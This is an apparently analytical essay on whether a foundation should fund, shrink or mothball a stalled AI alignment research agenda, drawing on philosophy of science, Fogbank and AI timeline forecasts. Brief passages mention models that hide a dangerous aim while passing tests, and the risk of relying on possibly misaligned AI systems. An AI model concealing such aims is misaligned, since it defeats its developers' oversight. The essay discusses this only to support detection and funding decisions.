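Historians can help us estimate *m*, but their accounts are unreliable for *q* because they write mostly about programmes that recovered. Suppose 10 of 100 stalled programmes eventually recover, and historians describe all 10 recoveries but only 5 of the 90 failures. A reader of those 15 cases will conclude that two-thirds of stalled programmes recover, when the true share is a tenth.

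This is survivorship bias, and adding more famous recoveries makes it worse. Some failures are well known, such as the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. But most failed programmes were small, and nobody had a reason to write their history.

The bias also affects *m*, in the opposite direction. A programme that stalls for two years and then succeeds looks like ordinary research, so few people call it a recovery. Heliocentrism and atomism are memorable partly because they took so long. A foundation that relies on famous cases will therefore be too optimistic about whether its agenda can recover and too pessimistic about how quickly.

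Even with a complete list, someone would have to decide what counts as a recovery. Prout's exact rule, for example, was false, but a looser version of his idea was right. A programme that is still stalled may also recover later. Alignment agendas differ from theories of matter, too, in that the method they are looking for may not exist.

A better estimate would start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. A funder could list every alignment project that lost its main support in a given year and check on each one ten years later, including the forgotten ones. Conant's list of five ways to make material for a bomb was made before the outcomes were known, but it covers only well-funded methods in applied physics, so it is little help with alignment. The field of alignment is too young to have a good list.

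The foundation can at least revise *q* as it goes. If it starts at 50%, then after *s* years without a recovery it should believe

*q* = e^(−*s*/*m*) ÷ (e^(−*s*/*m*) + 1)

With *m* = 10, two bad years reduce *q* to 45%, and ten reduce it to 27%. With *m* = 50, two bad years reduce it only to 49%, and ten to 45%. If the researchers dismiss two years of failure because good ideas take half a century, they also have to accept the 11%. Saying instead that a recovery is probably ten years away means that the same failures lower *q* more.

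This also partly answers Feyerabend, who asked why anyone who had waited ten years should not wait eleven. In the model, a recoverable agenda has the same chance of succeeding in the eleventh year as it had in the first. But by then the foundation has less reason to think the agenda is recoverable, and less time to use the result.

### What the next grant would change

An agenda may recover without the grant, so the chance that the grant makes it recover may be lower than the chance that it recovers at all. The discovery of isotopes vindicated part of Prout's hypothesis without any help from its supporters, and other people may keep working on the agenda if the foundation stops funding it.

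Suppose the agenda has a mean recovery time of 10 years with the eight researchers and 50 years without them, when only a few outsiders continue the work. The foundation is considering a five-year grant, after which the slower pace returns. On the March timelines, the grant raises the chance of recovery in time from 11% to 27%, though both figures must still be multiplied by *q*.

Of those 16 percentage points, 7 come from the four-year arrival, about 4 from the eight-year one and about 5 from the twenty-year one. Most of the grant's effect therefore comes from the two earlier arrivals, even though most of the agenda's total chance depends on a late one. If transformative AI is twenty years away, outsiders have a long time to make progress without the grant.

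The comparison also needs a price for the best other use of the money. Suppose the foundation could pay eight people to test current models instead, with a 40% chance of a result worth a twentieth as much as a recovered agenda. That is equivalent to a 2% chance of recovering the agenda. The grant is better if

*q* × 16% > 2%

so *q* has to be above about 12%. On the shorter timelines, the grant adds only 11 points, and *q* has to be above 18%. This assumes that the tests produce results within months, so that shorter timelines do not reduce their value.

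The best other use may not be research. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, debated whether money reduces more risk through alignment work or through slowing AI, and each persuaded the other on many points. In the model, slowing AI makes persistence more valuable. If a campaign moved ten percentage points of probability from arrival in one year to arrival in eight years, it would raise the 36% to 41%. This gain is smaller than the five-year grant's, but it would apply to every agenda in the field.

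### Dividing researchers between agendas

So far the calculation has assumed that the foundation must keep all eight people on the agenda or none. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community may do best if some of its members work on an approach that all of them consider less promising. One more person may add much more to a neglected approach than to a crowded one.

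We can reproduce his reasoning with made-up numbers. A promising agenda with *n* researchers succeeds with probability 60% × (1 − e^(−*n*/2)), and a stalled one with probability 20% × (1 − e^(−*n*/2)). The two succeed or fail independently, and the foundation wants at least one to succeed.

| Researchers on the promising agenda | Researchers on the stalled agenda | Chance that at least one succeeds |
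|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 58.9% |
| 7 | 1 | 61.5% |
| 6 | 2 | 62.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 62.1% |

The best division of the eight researchers puts two on the stalled agenda. If each joined whichever agenda was more likely to succeed, all eight would choose the promising one. Kitcher pointed out that a desire for credit can help. If the members of a successful team share the credit equally, each of eight people on the promising agenda can expect 7.4% of the credit for a success, while one who moves alone to the stalled agenda can expect 7.9%. A second person would lose by following, so researchers seeking credit would split seven and one, which is closer to the best division than having all eight on the promising agenda.

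If a deadline halves the stalled agenda's ceiling to 10% and leaves the other agenda's unchanged, the best division becomes seven to one in favor of the other agenda, though this beats six to two by only 0.1 percentage points. The foundation therefore has some reason to cut a stalled agenda sharply, but less reason to drop it entirely.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman studied how a community can lose a good idea. He simulated scientists who choose between two methods, use whichever has done better so far, and learn from the results of their contacts. When everyone sees all the results, early bad luck can lead the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections settle more slowly but choose correctly more often. Stubborn members have a similar effect,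 but a community that is both poorly connected and very stubborn can stay divided for too long.

Zollman's historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach samples, and most researchers dropped the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. If a few stubborn specialists had kept working on it, they might have corrected the error years earlier.

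His result supports tenacity, but tenacious communities take longer to reach an answer. Medicine could wait for a more reliable answer about ulcers, although patients suffered in the meantime. Alignment researchers may prefer a decent answer in 2029 to the right answer in 2040.

### Exploring with little time left

Most of the benefit of trying an uncertain method comes in later years, when people can use what they learned. Suppose the foundation has a method that solves five small problems a year. A new method has a 20% chance of solving ten a year and otherwise solves none, and a one-year trial will show which.

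During the trial year, the foundation can expect two solved problems instead of five, which is three fewer. In each later year, it can expect 0.2 × 5 = 1 extra solved problem, because it can switch to the new method if the trial succeeds and return to the old one if it fails. The trial therefore breaks even when four years remain, including the trial year.

The average time left under the March weights is 7.5 years, so the trial is clearly worthwhile. Under the shorter timelines, the average is 3.7 years, so the foundation should stay with its current method, even though neither method has become better or worse in the meantime.

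The same trial would still be worthwhile if it took three months, since it would then use a quarter as much research time. This is a reason to adopt something like Google DeepMind's two-week limit rather than give up exploration altogether. It is not a reason to pursue an agenda whose first informative result is three years away.

### If nothing can work soon

*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* makes an argument that seems to reverse all this. Suppose that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon and that no available research can reduce the risk in time. Then near-term work is useless, and researchers should choose long projects that might help if the catastrophe comes late, however unlikely that is.

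The logic is sound, and it would hold with a somewhat weaker premise. With *q* at 10% and *m* at 50, a slow agenda has a 1.1% chance of succeeding in time, so it beats any near-term project with a lower chance of an equally good result.

But the premise is still hard to defend. The essay's author does not hold it, and a commenter objected that most near-term approaches have not failed, because almost nobody has tried them. Mowshowitz wrote in November that he had not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. He also thought a plan was bad if it needed more time than that, or if it had no fallback in case the crucial events came later. But a project that does not make success likely can still be worth funding if it lowers the risk by one percentage point.

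The argument also compares research only with other research. A foundation that believed no research could succeed before a catastrophe in 2028 would have a strong reason to spend its money on delaying the catastrophe.

### Whether timelines matter

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth argued that forecasts rarely affect what researchers should do. He thought a team could implement, test and deploy the best current alignment idea within about 18 months, and probably within six. If transformative AI was further away than that, he thought researchers should look for better ideas. Decisions about training new people depended on a horizon of about five years. He wrote that the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years might matter greatly for survival, but not for most decisions.

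The model gives a counterexample. One project is slow, with a mean time to success of 50 years, and another is quick, with a mean of 5. Both could certainly succeed eventually, and the slow one would be worth three times as much.

| Arrival | Slow project: chance of success | Quick project: chance of success | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16% | 83% | Quick |
| 100 years | 86% | Nearly 100% | Slow |

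A commenter called sudo made the same objection without the arithmetic, citing work on defining agency as research that needs a long time and could be hugely valuable. Wentworth replied that the important foundational progress comes from problems that block many approaches at once, so each solution is useful as soon as it appears. If he is right, the model's all-or-nothing payoff is wrong. The history of atomism partly supports him, because chemists had reliable atomic weights by the 1860s, nearly half a century before Perrin's experiments. The foundation can check this for its own agenda by asking whether other groups have used anything the team produced in the past two years.

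Another commenter, Daniel Paleka, pointed out that timelines are related to what the first dangerous systems look like. If those systems come soon, they will probably resemble current models, so detailed work on current models will still apply. Wentworth agreed that the type of system matters a great deal but thought researchers should study that question directly.

Wentworth also made an exception to his argument for a serious chance of transformative AI within 18 months. In 2022, most forecasters were very confident that it was further away. Lifland and his co-authors now put the chance of reaching their milestone within the next thirteen months at 35–65%. Anyone who accepts both their forecast and Wentworth's exception should be preparing the best available method for use.

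The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, makes a broader version of the claim in *enough about ai timelines we already know what we need to*. According to the essay, a plan that changes with every small revision to the forecasts is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. The foundation's grant is less fragile, because in the example above, replacing the March timelines with the much shorter ones reverses the decision only if the foundation puts *q* between 12% and 18%.

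## Small dormant efforts compared with other hedges

The foundation might turn down the full grant and still not want to lose the agenda. Say it sets aside $1.5 million a year, enough for five researchers at $300,000 each, in case the agenda turns out to matter later. It could use the money in four ways:

- **A small live team.** Five of the eight researchers carry on.
- **A written archive.** The team spends its last months preparing its notes, code and data for later researchers or AI, and the foundation pays someone part-time to keep them usable.
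- **Work that pays soon.** Five people test and improve current models instead.
- **Gaining time.** The foundation pays for campaigns or policy research aimed at delaying transformative AI.

The first two options both preserve the agenda, at very different prices. Shipping companies face a similar choice.

### The price of upkeep

The owner of an oil tanker that is losing money can scrap it or lay it up. A laid-up tanker earns nothing and still needs maintenance, but returning it to service costs much less than buying a new one. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck worked out when mothballing pays in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Scrapping is final, so an owner who is unsure about future freight rates has a reason to delay it. But if upkeep is expensive, or reviving the ship costs nearly as much as buying another, the owner should never lay it up.

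Their full theory deals with prices that change continuously. A simpler rule is enough for the foundation, which should keep an effort alive if

yearly upkeep < chance of needing it that year × (money saved + months saved × value of a month)

The savings are relative to restarting cold. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an event that makes the foundation want forty people on the agenda. The restart figures below are invented. The last three columns give the expected yearly cost in millions of dollars, each assuming a different cost per month of delay.

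| Kept in the meantime | Yearly upkeep | Restart | Month costs $0 | Month costs $1 million | Month costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $6 million, 15 months | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Archive | $0.1 million | $5 million, 12 months | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Five researchers | $1.5 million | $1 million, 3 months | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The foundation spends $1.5 million a year on the team to save an expected $0.5 million, so the case for the team depends on the value of the twelve months. The team is better than keeping nothing if a month is worth more than about $830,000, and better than the archive if a month is worth more than about $1.1 million. The comparison with the archive is fairer because the archive costs so little.

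Saving nine months does not always matter, though. If the enlarged team needs a year to produce a working method, it finishes 15 months after the warning when it starts from five researchers, and 24 months after when it starts from the archive. The five researchers make a difference only if the warning comes between 15 and 24 months before the dangerous system, because with less warning both restarts finish too late, and with more both finish in time. If 30% of warnings fell in that window and the agenda worked, the team would make the difference in about 3% of years, at a cost of roughly $47 million each time.

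The comparison with a laid-up tanker understates the team's value, because the five researchers keep working and may solve the problem themselves, so part of their pay buys research. But a team is harder to keep in reserve than a ship, because researchers find other jobs.

### What written records lose

The table assumes that an archive saves only three of the fifteen months. The best evidence on this comes from nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If designers retire without training successors, that skill is lost, and later designers would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

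The best evidence in the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that building a bomb takes skill as well as a written design is the Soviet copy of the American plutonium bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. According to the article, excellent physicists with Stalin's full support then needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the four years overstate how much the missing skill mattered.

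Britain complicates the case. It also set out to copy the bomb, and although several of its scientists had worked on the original, it too took longer than the Manhattan Project. Having a few experienced people evidently did not make the restart quick, which counts against keeping a small live team as well as against keeping an archive.

The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that American weapons scientists in New Mexico and California were recording what they knew in a secret archive, because they feared that in 10 or 20 years nobody would be able to maintain the stockpile. Designers at both laboratories had insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that their computer programs, some with up to a million lines of code, did not replace human judgement.

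Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The US government made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the factory. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, needed to make more. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

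The agency saw the danger and planned to build a new factory early, practise in a surviving pilot plant, and develop a substitute material. The factory opened about a year late. The agency used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003 and then moved the money to more urgent programmes, though it paid for some further work from 2004. It put off the substitute until 2007 because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

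In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. The problems delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year and cost $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to fixing production and $23 million to the substitute. A similar amount, $24 million, paid for actual mothballing, which kept the assembly plant on standby for a year and maintained the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

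Sources disagree about how much of the delay came from lost skill. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having forgotten the recipe but admitted that retirements had made the restart harder. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the agency only had to give the work some emphasis. GAO partly supports this, since it found that the factory's lateness accounted for almost exactly the length of the delay.

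In its own 2009 account, Los Alamos confirmed that the agency had lost nearly all its institutional knowledge of Fogbank, as TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts. Los Alamos traced the bad batches to a missing impurity, which the old process had left in the material and the new one removed. The original makers had never known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written this down or taught it to anyone. The way to preserve the working process was to keep making Fogbank, or at least to keep the pilot plant running.

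Alignment theory should survive on paper better than experimental work does. Rayleigh could still follow Waterston's manuscript after it had gone unpublished for 47 years. Experimental work on models is closer to Fogbank, a warhead material that the US had to relearn how to make. A team that has trained hundreds of networks knows which settings tend to fail and which odd results to ignore, and much of that knowledge never gets published.

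### How far AI changes this

AI should make archives more valuable. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that people without a teacher could regain a lost skill only by long trial and error, and AI agents can do a lot of that quickly when the experiments run on computers. Researchers who work with AI assistants also leave transcripts of their failed attempts.

AI could greatly change the mothballing rule. If it cut the time and cost of restarting from the archive to four months and $2 million, keeping the five researchers would save one month and $1 million. The foundation should then keep them only if saving a month is worth more than $13 million.

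However, AI may also weaken the live team. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord pointed out that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it. Five people who delegate most of their work to AI agents for three years could end up less skilled than their job titles suggest.

Relying on AI researchers that might be misaligned is also riskier here. The foundation may well want its backup because current alignment methods turn out to have failed, and the AI systems available to restart the work would have been trained with those methods. Somebody would have to understand the agenda well enough to check the systems' results. This seems a better reason for keeping people than the months they save, but checking the work may require fewer than five people.

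### Two small efforts already under way

The Alignment Research Center, the small non-profit where Christiano is working on a theoretical backup plan, does not depend on one person. It carried on without him while he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026.

Such a plan might make it possible to estimate risks too rare for random testing to find. In a 2024 paper, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the centre tried to estimate how often a small language model would produce such rare outputs. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion conversations, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of catching it. A theory that could estimate that risk from the model's internal workings would not need a test to trigger the failure.

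The centre's work would become much more valuable if developers found that a model had passed every test and still had a hidden aim. But the theory would help only if it were developed enough for engineers to use and applied to more than small models.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at the research organisation Astera, works on a smaller scale and makes a more specific bet. His review of 2025, *My AGI safety research*, describes the view that has guided him since he was blogging as a hobby in 2019. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is different from the large language models behind today's AI and more powerful. In his view, nobody knows how it works, but someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent it, and the result will be superintelligence.

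If such a system had a learning algorithm like the brain's, its developers would also need to give it motives similar to people's better ones. Byrnes spent 2024 on how innate human drives such as compassion and the wish to follow norms might work in the brain. In 2025 he tried to apply this work to alignment and plainly reported that progress had slowed, comparing the change to going from "zipping down a street" to wading through waist-deep mud. By Lakatos's standard, one slow year is weak evidence against a research programme.

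His work would matter most if a company built a system that learned more like a person than a language model does. Such a system might be decades away, or it might come soon after AI automates AI research, because automated researchers could find the learning algorithm themselves. If language models became transformative without that algorithm, his main research would lose much of its value. Some of his knowledge would still apply to language models, and in summer 2026 he was writing about how they become misaligned.

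Neither effort is strictly dormant, because neither is the remnant of a much larger one. But they show that a small group, or even one person, can keep a distinct approach going for years. Byrnes's effort is the more fragile, because if he changed his mind or fell ill, there would be no colleague to explain his many posts.

### Gaining time

The value of a delay depends on its length, and the delays that companies have imposed on themselves so far are short.

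On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

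In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. The postponement is probably short mainly because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime.

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects such waiting periods to do more, because they would slow every round of AI improving AI. The next table combines his medians with the earlier recovery formula. The last two columns give the chance that a recoverable agenda still stalled at the original deadline recovers in the extra time. *m* is the mean recovery time in years.

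| Measure | Time gained | *m* = 10 | *m* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 3 days | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 4 weeks | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 60–90-day wait required by law | 4 months | 3% | 0.7% |
| International agreement | 10 years | 63% | 18% |

The figures for the two waiting periods refer to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland estimates 3.5 to 5 months for the 60–90-day period, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The ten years are an assumption, not a forecast.

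The measures that companies have taken voluntarily give a slow agenda almost no useful extra time. What a company does during them may matter more. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. In six weeks, 100 people do more than eleven person-years of work, which would take the foundation's eight researchers nearly a year and a half. But those employees are working on urgent problems, and their work does not revive a stalled theory.

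Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that researchers at the AI Futures Project went much further in July, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research now and try to negotiate one. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

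Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block training that is too dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but doubts the first requirements would constrain companies much, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little.

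Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause. After a pause, development resumes unless someone objects, while a moratorium stays in force until society decides to lift it. The risk is that companies collect computing power just below the limit and race as soon as the limit is lifted. Ord replies that most people who say countries could never verify an agreement have thought about it for less than a day. During the Cold War, the Americans ended up sawing bombers in half and leaving the pieces where Soviet spy planes could see them.

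The likely length of a delay also affects whether a live team is worth maintaining. If a ten-year moratorium were likely, the foundation could rely on the archive, because losing nine months to a slower restart would hardly matter. But if a delay would probably gain only a few months, a slow restart could use up all of them.

A budget of $1.5 million is too small to secure a ten-year moratorium, but it might pay several people to work out how inspectors could verify an agreement. If their work made such a moratorium one percentage point more likely, it would add up to 0.6 percentage points to the chance of recovery for every recoverable agenda with a mean recovery time of ten years. That would be a very good use of the money, but one percentage point is a lot to expect from a few people.

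### One bet or many

Ord argues for a portfolio because nobody knows whether transformative AI is two years away or twenty, so somebody should be preparing for each possibility. He grants that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete, more neglected, and meant for the period when society is least prepared. But he thinks it is a mistake for everyone to plan as if one date were certain, so he rejects the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He would have people specialise, with some planning for an early arrival and others for a late one.

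The value lost by waiting depends on the forecast. If a project produces results only after five years, and is worth nothing if transformative AI comes first, it keeps 80% of its expected value on Ord's distribution, so it has to be 1.25 times as good as a project that produces results at once. On the March timelines used in the earlier calculation, it keeps 37% and must be 2.7 times as good. On the shorter ones, it keeps 15% and must be 6.7 times as good. Ord guessed in his March essay that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time. On the shortest timelines, that would be true much less often.

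A commenter on that essay argued for concentrating on short timelines because early arrival is more dangerous, so work that helps in that case prevents more harm, and because it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. The commenter also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, generally more so than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI comes early. This may be too optimistic about tests of current models, since a test designed for the models of 2027 may provide little information about a different kind of AI in 2040.

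Switching projects also takes time and can lead to worse work. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who give up a project that might peak in 2029, spend months looking for a faster one, and end up with a worse one that may not even achieve more in the short run. The foundation's researchers already know their agenda, and some would take months to become useful elsewhere.

People who expect superintelligence soon also don't always concentrate their efforts on one approach. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, said in an interview with Tom Reed (2026) that he expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. His new non-profit, Resolution, pursues a portfolio of neglected research bets. Irving thinks the companies' similar plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Uncertainty about which method will work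 can justify a portfolio even when the date seems fairly certain.

The field can have a diversified portfolio without every funder diversifying. A foundation with $1.5 million might do best to spend it all on one neglected approach, provided it has checked what others are funding. The five researchers it funds add little insurance if three other funders already support the same theory, but if nobody else does, closing the team ends the field's work on it.

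### Conditions for keeping a dormant effort

The team has to be large enough to survive departures. If each researcher has a 20% chance of leaving in any year and the foundation replaces nobody, the chance that at least one remains after three years is 51% for a team of one, 76% for two, 88% for three and 97% for five. A team of three provides most of the protection for $900,000 a year, and one remaining researcher can train others. This calculation assumes that departures are independent, but MIRI's theorists all left at once when their employer ended its support. The foundation should therefore commit the team's money for the whole period instead of renewing it each year.

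Those three people should keep using the method, for example by trying it on each new generation of models. Fogbank's makers did not know everything their process depended on, and researchers who have only read their own old papers for three years may not either.

The foundation also has to name the event that would make it expand the team. "Alignment looks harder than expected" is too vague, because people will disagree about whether it has happened. For a theory like the Alignment Research Center's, the event could be an independent audit finding a dangerous hidden aim in a model that had passed its developer's tests. For Byrnes's work, it could be a system that learns new jobs from about as much experience as a person needs, without training on large amounts of text. Someone outside the team should judge whether the event has occurred, because the team will want the answer to be yes.

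Money for the expansion must be available when the event comes. GAO found that the Fogbank precautions had no guaranteed funding, and that the manager who depended on the new factory had no authority over its construction. In the example above, restarting from a live team costs $1 million. By keeping three researchers instead of five, the foundation could save that sum in less than two years, though a smaller team might need longer to expand.

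Finally, the foundation should set a date for review before the period begins, perhaps 18 months ahead. At the review, it can update the numbers in the mothballing rule. It should ask whether the event has become more likely and whether it would still leave at least 15 months to act. It should also test how well the best available AI system can restart the work from the archive. If the system can do this in a few weeks, and people outside the team can check the results, the foundation should close the team and keep the archive.
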